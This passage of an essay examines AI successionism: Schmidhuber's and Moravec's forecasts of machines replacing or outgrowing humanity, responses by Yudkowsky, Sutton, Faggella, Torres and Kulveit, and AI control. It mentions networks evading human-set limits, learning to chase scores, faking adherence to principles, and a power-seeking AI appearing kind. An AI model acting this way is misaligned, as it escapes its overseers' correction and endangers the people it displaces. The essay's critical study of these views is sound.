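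The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, and its far edge is roughly 75,000 light years from Earth. To reach it in 300,000 years, the expansion would have to average a quarter of the speed of light, including stops to build new factories. To reach it in two million years, it would have to average about 4%. Schmidhuber often says that only the speed of light will limit the AIs, but that applies only to AIs travelling by radio. Physical machines have to arrive first and build the receiver, as he concedes in a parenthesis in the Scientific American essay. At the speed of Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, the trip would take more than a billion years. Even so, his estimates break no physical law, and a billion years is short compared with the age of the galaxy.

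Schmidhuber told Fridman that AIs would fill the entire visible universe within a few times its present age. This is wrong because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Even a radio signal sent today would never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light years away. Only about a twentieth of the galaxies in the observable universe are closer than that.

If expansion is this easy, another civilization might have done it already. As a boy, Schmidhuber wondered whether the voids between clusters of galaxies were regions where AIs were using up all the starlight, until he learned that gravity explains the voids. He now thinks it plausible that ours is the first civilization in this part of the universe to get so far. That would fit the lack of any visible sign of such expansion, but so would civilizations rarely or never building such machines.

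### Ever shorter intervals

Schmidhuber has also looked in history for signs that a great change is near. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he cited Moravec's *Robot* on computing power and counted backwards from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. People spread out of Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, invented the bow and arrow at 256, took up farming at 128 and began to write at 64. The early industrial revolution came at 4 lifetimes, the first commercial computers at 1, and personal computers and the Web at one half. Each interval is half as long as the one before, so the events converge on 2040.

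Schmidhuber allowed each date an error of not much more than 10%, but the oldest ones are off by more than that. He puts the main migration out of Africa about 41,000 years ago, while most researchers put it at least 50,000 years ago. Archaeologists in South Africa have also found likely arrowheads some 60,000 years old, three times the age he gives.

Schmidhuber has deeper doubts about the pattern himself. He was born in 1963, would love to see the predicted event and should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040, so he had a motive to notice dates that fit. He also imagined a historian in 1525 who could have predicted that history would converge around 1540, because Western printing had arrived around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later and the Reformation began 24 years after that. He suspected that such patterns appear because people remember the recent past in more detail.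 If a history book gives one chapter to the last century, one to the two centuries before that and one to the four before those, history will seem to speed up towards the present whatever happened. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the same suspicion and gives the example of somebody who wanted to add Facebook to the list of milestones.

This objection is strong enough that the pattern should not count as evidence for 2040. Schmidhuber still uses the pattern. *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026), a report on a talk he gave in Croatia that May, describes him presenting modern AI as the next step in a series of ever quicker leaps.

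### Frogs, ants and Elon Musk

When people ask what far smarter AIs would mean for them, Schmidhuber usually answers that beings attend mostly to their equals. In 2017 he told the consulting firm BCG that politicians are interested in other politicians, frogs in other frogs, and that superintelligent AIs will be interested in other superintelligent AIs. People are smarter than ants but do not set out to kill them all, and he added that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people.

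He has made this argument to Elon Musk, who had compared the danger of AI with that of nuclear warheads. Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence* quotes him as saying in 2018 that he had talked to Musk "for hours" to allay Musk's fears. He said the beings to worry about are those who resemble you and share your goals, because they may become your competitors.

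The claim overstates the ants' weight. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in *PNAS* in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person, but that they contain only about a fifth as much carbon as humanity does. Ants are nonetheless doing well, unlike frogs. Jennifer Luedtke and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that about 41% of amphibian species are at risk of extinction, most commonly because people are taking their habitat for farming and other uses.

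A farmer who drains a marsh does not hate the frogs there or share any goals with them, but needs the same land. Builders destroy ant nests for the same reason. Schmidhuber came close to granting that such harm requires neither hatred nor shared goals in The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), where he acknowledged that humans have accidentally exterminated many species. He then repeated that AIs would have no wish to exterminate us, but did not address whether they might do so by accident.

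Schmidhuber's best reply would be that ants as a whole have survived us, even if particular nests have not, and that people are far better than ants at protecting themselves. But ants are small and can live in the cracks of a city, while eight billion people need farmland, fresh water and a stable climate. People could also switch off early AIs or build rivals to them, and ants can do neither to us, so AIs would have a reason to pay attention to people while both were still on Earth.

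For that period Schmidhuber relies mainly on the market. Companies want to sell things that people like, and he estimates that about 95% of AI research aims to make human lives longer, healthier and easier. This is a fair reason to expect useful tools, but it does not apply to the AIs in his forecast that are no longer tools.

### Room for everyone

Schmidhuber also offers the reassurance that AIs will have little reason to fight over Earth, because space has two billion times as much sunlight. This argument has some merit, since asteroids are easier to mine than a planet with strong gravity, and machines do not need air.

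Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, answered this kind of argument in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He compared Earth's share of the Sun's light to about $77 out of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was then about $170 billion. Arnault would not give a stranger $77 merely because he would never miss it. Likewise, a superintelligence with a use for all the Sun's light would need some reason to leave Earth its share.

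AIs that surrounded the Sun with collectors would also block Earth's sunlight unless they deliberately left a gap. They would start on Earth, where the mines, power stations and factories already are, so they could use up much of the planet before building anything in the asteroid belt.

Musk's current plans show that work in space can easily accompany work on the ground. Ma (2026), in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*, reports that he expects this within five years because computing in orbit will be cheaper. Those computers would serve customers on Earth, and nobody proposes to leave the planet alone in exchange.

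Sparing Earth would take such a small share of the AIs' resources, however, that even a faint wish to do so might be enough. An AI that cared about people one billionth as much as it cared about everything else could still keep the gap open. This is the strongest version of Schmidhuber's argument, but it assumes that the AIs care about us a little, whereas the comparison with ants assumes only that they ignore us. It also assumes that, among trillions of competing AIs, the ones that care restrain the ones that don't.

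### Curiosity as protection

Schmidhuber expects AIs to be fascinated by life and by the civilization that produced them, and to want to understand both. In a January 2025 interview, which Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025) summarizes, he argued that this curiosity would motivate them to protect life.

But under his own theory, AIs' curiosity would protect us only for a time. The reward for studying something falls to zero once there is nothing more to learn from it, and he told Fridman that AIs will lose interest in life once they understand it. He then described "protection through lack of interest", meaning that AIs would leave us alone because we no longer interested them, but people would at that point be in the position of the frogs in the marsh.

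A curious AI may harm people even before it loses interest in them. Biologists kill animals in order to study them, and a curious agent gets its reward by running experiments. In the interview with The Hindu, Schmidhuber remarked that parents have to punish children who burn ants with a lens. In that example, punishment protects the ants from the children's curiosity. His design also has the agent store all its data permanently, so an AI with a detailed enough record of human life might keep learning from the record without needing the people.

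Schmidhuber could answer that life is too complicated for anyone to finish understanding, and that each generation's new jokes, songs and quarrels would give the AIs more to learn. That may well be true, but in his theory an agent also drops a subject when it can learn more easily elsewhere, and he expects AIs to find one another far more interesting than us. A few specialists might stay, since in 2024 he predicted that there would be AI historians who wanted every detail of how AI began. Whether they could protect anybody would depend on how much influence they had.

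A designer could instead give AIs a lasting concern for people, alongside curiosity or in place of it. Schmidhuber supports research on this aim, known as alignment, but doubts that it can succeed everywhere. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, from 2011, he called attempts to guarantee that every AI will be friendly "doomed". Once the recipe for a self-improving AI is public, he argued, users will give such AIs all sorts of goals, including some that conflict with human goals, and physics and competition will determine which goals spread. This argument is hard to reconcile with his reassurances. In June 2023 he told the podcast MLST that there is "no proof that we will be safe forever", which reflects his arguments more accurately.

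### A welcome without a family

Schmidhuber welcomes the future he predicts. In the Scientific American essay he wrote that humans will play no significant part in spreading intelligence through the cosmos, and added, "But that's OK." In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, from April 2017, he said that he had been trying since the 1980s to build something capable of replacing him, and that this was "the natural next step for mankind". He called the spread of AI through the galaxy amazing and wonderful.

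Schmidhuber welcomes the departure of AIs for space because he thinks the universe has been moving towards greater complexity, and that AI is a step comparable to the origin of life. He thinks people should be glad to have contributed. Even if the trend is real, it is not necessarily good. A war can be more complex than a peace, but few people would prefer it for that reason. As with Moravec's heirs, much depends on whether the machines feel anything. Schmidhuber believes they would, since he holds that learning robots have felt pain since about 1990. By pain he means a negative signal that the robot learns to avoid, and he sees no objective way to tell its emotions from an animal's. Someone who doubts that such a signal hurts has no reason yet to share his delight.

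Schmidhuber says less than Moravec about resistance. He argues that nobody can stop AI, but seldom that stopping it would be wrong. He told MLST that people could still channel it in directions that are good for them. He doesn't predict that humans will die out. He expects them to keep inventing what he calls luxury jobs, which mostly involve dealing with other humans, while the AIs make the decisions that shape the universe.

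Moravec wanted people to see the machines as their children, and he hoped that the children would look after their parents, or at least re-create them. Schmidhuber describes no such bond, and he compares learning machines with babies only to explain how they learn. He agrees with Moravec that uploading is physically possible and that uploaded people would have to change beyond recognition to keep up with the AIs. He said in July 2026 that those who refused to change would stay human "for nostalgic reasons" and matter little. When asked whether he would upload himself, he said he hadn't given it much thought.

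This spares Schmidhuber Moravec's difficulty in showing that descendants of our culture are our children. But he also cannot appeal to what children owe their parents, so in his account the safety of everyone on Earth depends on the AIs being interested or uninterested in us at the right times. When an audience member asked him in 2024 how he would like to be remembered, he said he hoped his kids would remember him as a decent dad, and guessed that he would be one tiny piece of a puzzle to the AI historians.

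## How these ideas reached today's successionists, and what Moravec says now

Moravec stopped publishing and giving talks a few years after *Robot*, so his ideas reached today's successionists mostly through other people, several of whom changed them. The influence is clear when one writer quotes or cites another. Often, though, two people have only said similar things, which is weak evidence of influence, since Butler reached much the same forecast in 1863 by thinking about watches.

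### The mailing lists and Kurzweil

Moravec's most avid readers in the 1990s included the Extropians, technology enthusiasts who met on an internet mailing list. According to the podcast *The AI Doomers*, they discussed colonies on Mars and ways to live for hundreds of years. Many wore tags showing that they had arranged for Alcor, a cryonics organisation, to freeze their heads.

A 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了*, names Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as people who took up Moravec's questions on the early lists. They asked whether an AI could keep improving itself, how fast it would improve, and whether anyone could speed this up.

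Hanson debated Moravec in print in 1998. That year, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* used Moravec's retina calculation alongside another method that gave a figure a thousand times higher. Bostrom had also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, whose new journal published Moravec's 1998 paper on when hardware would match the brain.

The influence of these ideas on Yudkowsky is harder to establish, because he took much of his picture of the future from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), which he wrote as a teenager, he said he would side with superintelligent machines over humanity if he had to choose. He assumed at the time that any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. In the early 2000s he decided that a mind could be brilliant at pursuing almost any goal, including a worthless one, and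 he has since warned about the superintelligent machines he still expects.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil used Moravec's work on the retina to help estimate the brain's computing power. His best-known graph shows how many calculations per second $1,000 has bought since 1900, and is essentially the curve Moravec drew in *Mind Children*. Huxiu describes Kurzweil's growth charts as deeply influenced by Moravec. But Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, so his readers could accept the curve without welcoming the replacement of humans.

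Some of them drew the opposite lesson. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said that an earlier book of Kurzweil's persuaded him that human-level AI was coming within decades, and he has long regarded AI as a grave danger. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen became eager to interview Moravec after writing *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on how neural networks improve as they grow (Gwern 2026, *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*). Here too the influence concerns how much computing power intelligence needs, and Moravec's forecast has spread much further than his approval of the outcome.

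### Sutton quotes Moravec

The clearest exception is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In July 2023 he gave a talk called "AI Succession" for a conference in Shanghai, arguing that people should prepare for succession and not fear it. Lovely, in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, credits Sutton with saying that AI "could displace us from existence", but Sutton was quoting Moravec's *Robot*. In that passage, Moravec says he is less alarmed by the possibility than many people are because he regards the machines as our progeny. He advises us to give them every advantage and to "bow out when we can no longer contribute."

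So Sutton took the value judgement and the advice from Moravec, as well as the forecast. In the book, Moravec immediately adds that people can probably arrange a comfortable retirement first. Sutton offers nothing like Moravec's pensions or built-in law. He prefers cooperation between people and AIs to either controlling the other, and in the 2023 talk he asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient.

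In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable. He said that humanity cannot agree on a common course because no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. The argument depends most on the first step, which is weaker than it sounds, because countries have agreed to restrict some weapons without a world government. The last step is only a tendency, and a brilliant adviser with no money and no vote can stay poor for a long time.

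Even if all four steps hold, they do not make the outcome good. Moravec thought the machines' descent from our culture made them our children. Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or as something alien and be horrified. If people can choose, someone who chooses horror has made no mistake, and Sutton needs another reason why that person should step aside.

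In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023), Hanson compares AIs with our biological descendants. He argues that much of what people fear about AI would happen without it, because our descendants would eventually think differently from us, reject some of our values and hold all the power. He thinks people who accept this from their great-great-grandchildren should explain why they would not accept it from machines.

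One answer is that the pace matters. When change takes many generations, each generation lives out its life and brings up the next, whereas AI might displace living people who have not agreed to it. We can also be fairly sure that our great-great-grandchildren will have feelings. Hanson's argument is still good against anyone who objects to AIs only because they will be different. He knew Moravec's work, though he could have reached this argument without it.

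### A successor that need not be an heir

Google's co-founder Larry Page is often cited as a successionist too. According to Lovely, Page called superintelligent AI the next step in evolution and reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from it as "sentimental nonsense". These views resemble Moravec's, and Moravec's ideas could have reached Page through Kurzweil, whom he hired at Google in 2012, but no influence is documented. Effective accelerationism, an online movement for faster technological progress, also resembles Moravec's thinking without a documented link to it. Its founding notes, from 2022, profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", but they base their argument on thermodynamics, not on anything Moravec wrote.

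The entrepreneur Dan Faggella has changed the idea more than anyone. His "worthy successor" is an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. *Wired* reported that in June 2025 he gathered about a hundred guests in a San Francisco mansion to discuss what such an AI would be like. Above all, he wants the successor to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. He has at least an indirect link to Moravec through Sutton, who quotes Moravec and whom Faggella interviewed at length for a series on the subject.

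Moravec called the machines our children because they would carry human culture. Faggella requires a successor to be conscious and to keep growing in ability, and it could do both without carrying any human culture. The consciousness requirement is an improvement, since Moravec gave little attention to whether the heirs would experience anything. But Faggella's criteria also remove the family tie. A worthy successor from another planet would have just as good a claim to Earth, and few people would feel obliged to hand the planet over.

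Faggella also thinks it would be wrong to align AI permanently with human values, because this would limit the future to what one species happens to care about. Someone in the Middle Ages who had fixed moral opinion for ever would have done great harm, and people today may be just as mistaken. But Faggella still needs some form of alignment. His view that consciousness and the growth of new abilities are valuable is itself a human judgment, and an AI will not pursue them unless somebody builds it to. He objects to aligning AI with *narrow* values. Moravec, who wanted all of company law written into his robots, never suggested that it was wrong to shape a machine's goals.

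Faggella wants governments to coordinate so that companies do not race to build an unworthy successor, and he does not tell people to stand aside now. He accepts the most demanding version of the value judgement, but he also urges people to resist most of the machines that might replace us.

Less careful versions of the view appear to be common in private. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says AI researchers often say in conversation that favouring people over AI is a sort of "mind virus". The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley host congratulating his dinner guests on belonging to the last generation that needs to think about having biological children, because they could upload themselves instead. These are anecdotes, and the second is a guest's paraphrase of what the host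 said. The host also departed from Moravec, for whom the machines were the children and uploading was a consolation for people who did not want to miss the future.

### The bootloader, and what Schmidhuber passed on

In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which draws on Moravec's work, on Twitter. The next day he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, used the same image in his 2017 essay *The Merge*, where he also predicted that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. Musk used the phrase again in October 2026.

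Moravec's forecast therefore did reach Musk through Bostrom, but Musk's and Altman's remarks did not welcome the outcome it predicted. Musk said in 2014 that he hoped the forecast was wrong. Altman presented humanity serving as a bootloader for machines as the outcome to avoid, by merging with them.

*In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) claims a broader influence. Wright quotes Moravec's 1987 hope that we could "take pride" in machines that call themselves our descendants, and says this vision found a receptive audience in Silicon Valley. But the article cites nobody there who read Moravec, and its examples of successionists are weak. The investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, then said yes and talked about transforming people's bodies. The investor Marc Andreessen wants humanity to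 master the cosmos. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) names Kurzweil among its many "patron saints" but not Moravec.

Schmidhuber's influence is easier to trace in technical methods than in predictions about the future. Deepak Pathak and colleagues cited his work on artificial curiosity in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), where they rewarded a program playing *Super Mario Bros.* for reaching situations it could not predict. His picture of AIs spreading through the galaxy resembles what Page and others have said, but Moravec, Vinge and much science fiction had made the idea familiar, so they need not have got it from him. Schmidhuber's talks with Musk are documented, but they evidently did not calm Musk's fears.

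### Moravec at 77

In April 2026 Moravec agreed to his first interview in many years. *New York* magazine published it as *Hans Moravec Was Right About AI. Is He Right About the Fate of Humanity?*, and Huxiu retells it in detail. He had left public life because he was tired of travelling to persuade people, and had gone to build industrial robots at Seegrid, which he co-founded. He is now retired and has myasthenia gravis, a disease that severely weakens the muscles. He spends most of the day in a recliner with an iPad, discussing nuclear power and starship designs with ChatGPT. He says his robot vacuum cleaner is the first to work as well as he had expected such machines to in the 1980s.

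Moravec stands by his forecast. In Huxiu's version he considers AI broadly on schedule, while in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial* (Handley, 2026) he says it is moving even faster than he expected. He still accepts that machines will replace us. He recalled a debate in Germany in which Weizenbaum accused him of proposing genocide and the audience took Weizenbaum's side. Moravec thought at the time that no species lasts for ever.

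That is true, but it does little to support his argument. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and ours is roughly 300,000 years old. Humanity will end at some point, but that is no reason to welcome its end this century, just as a person's mortality is no reason to welcome their death this afternoon.

Neural networks surprised Moravec. Geoffrey Hinton was developing the modern kind in the 1980s on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec did not take them seriously. He thought the researchers were like islanders who build a bamboo control tower and expect aeroplanes to land, because they were copying the outward form of the brain without understanding it. His own view, that AI needed faster computers, had met similar disbelief. McCarthy used to joke, Moravec recalled in 2004, that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec was right about the computers, but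 the programs that made use of them were the neural networks he had dismissed.

When Moravec planned the peaceful handover, he assumed that engineers would write a robot's mind as they write other software, and would decide every detail of its goals. Developers of neural networks instead choose a general layout and adjust billions of numbers until the network performs well on examples, and its abilities and inclinations develop along the way. Moravec now says that such networks already find ways around the limits people set, that he does not expect those limits to work very well, and that we will have to make way for the machines regardless.

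Developers today use something similar to the scoring modules into which Moravec's legislators would write the law. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the main network learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. But the second network also learns from examples, so it contains no written rules for a legislator to amend. After training, the main network usually runs without the second one, relying on the behavior it learned. If it learned to get high scores instead of doing what people wanted, rewording a law will not fix it.

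Developers can also write principles in ordinary English and train a network to follow them. This helps, but they then have to test whether it has learned the principles or only how to appear to follow them. Moravec's companies were supposed to have no desire to cheat, but nobody can yet look inside a large network and confirm that it has no such desire.

In the 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University excerpts in its collection of old predictions, Moravec expected that people who wrote the machines' laws well would live like slave owners whose servants never complained. The danger in that plan began with machines in space, where they would be free of the law. But if the law never takes hold inside the machines, they can be free of it on Earth too. Pensions would then be only as safe as the courts and tax offices that enforce them, which would presumably be using the same machines.

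Moravec is a retired engineer who never worked with these networks professionally, and he misjudged them once before. Today's failures of control do not prove that control is impossible. But if he is right, his forecast no longer needs the long detour through space, and his approval no longer comes with the safeguards that made it easier to share. His calm seems to depend little on either. He told the interviewer that he never expected to see the postbiological world, and he doesn't want to upload, which he thinks sounds uncomfortable and rather painful.

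### Handing over control and dying out

"Succession" can mean a handover, in which AIs make the decisions that shape the future but people may live on for as long as they like, or a replacement, in which people disappear. Either can happen without the other. People could live contentedly under a wise machine for a million years, or they could keep full control and still die out because everyone chose to upload or have no children.

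Handing power to AI has some appeal even to people who would hate to be replaced. A ruler kinder and cleverer than any human government might end war and poverty. But its subjects could not remove it if they had misjudged it, and they could hardly test it beforehand, since an AI that only wanted power would have good reason to seem kind. Many people would also rather govern themselves, even if they did it worse.

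A handover may also lead to replacement. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AIs take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them do so. No AI has to rebel for this to happen. Moravec's retired citizens are an extreme case, because they produce nothing and depend entirely on others following the rules.

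Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, thinks the main division in the debate over successionism is misplaced. Torres distinguishes the disappearance of our species from its disappearance without successors, and argues that many people who warn loudly about extinction object only to the second. In *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* (2025), Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed life. In Torres's view, only a few people are called "successionists" for a wish that is common among those who hope for a posthuman future, including some of the best-known opponents of AI.

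Torres is right that Yudkowsky's disagreement with the successionists is largely about which successors we would get. But Yudkowsky added that this is not the choice we face, and in practice he wants to stop the machines that Sutton wants to welcome. How the change comes about also matters, because letting people alter themselves freely over many centuries is different from building their replacements now. Torres could reply that people who chose to stay as they are might be pushed aside anyway, as Moravec expected.

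In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, published on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, Kulveit also offers an explanation of why more people are welcoming succession. He argues that it is uncomfortable to work on, or simply live with, a technology that might kill everyone, and that believing the outcome would be noble or that nobody can prevent it relieves the discomfort. He therefore expects such beliefs to spread whether or not they are true. The psychology is plausible, and it gives anyone who builds AI and finds succession beautiful a reason to check their thinking. But it can't refute Moravec or Sutton, because a belief that people hold for comfort can still be true. Fear of AI might also spread for reasons unrelated to whether it is justified.

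OpenAI's leaders have rejected even the milder of the two outcomes. In November 2026 Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman said that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. If Moravec is right that nobody can make these networks keep to the rules, no company could honestly show that it had adequate safeguards for a superintelligence, and Altman and Brockman would be committed to not building one. Moravec, who holds that belief, instead expects humans to make way for the machines.
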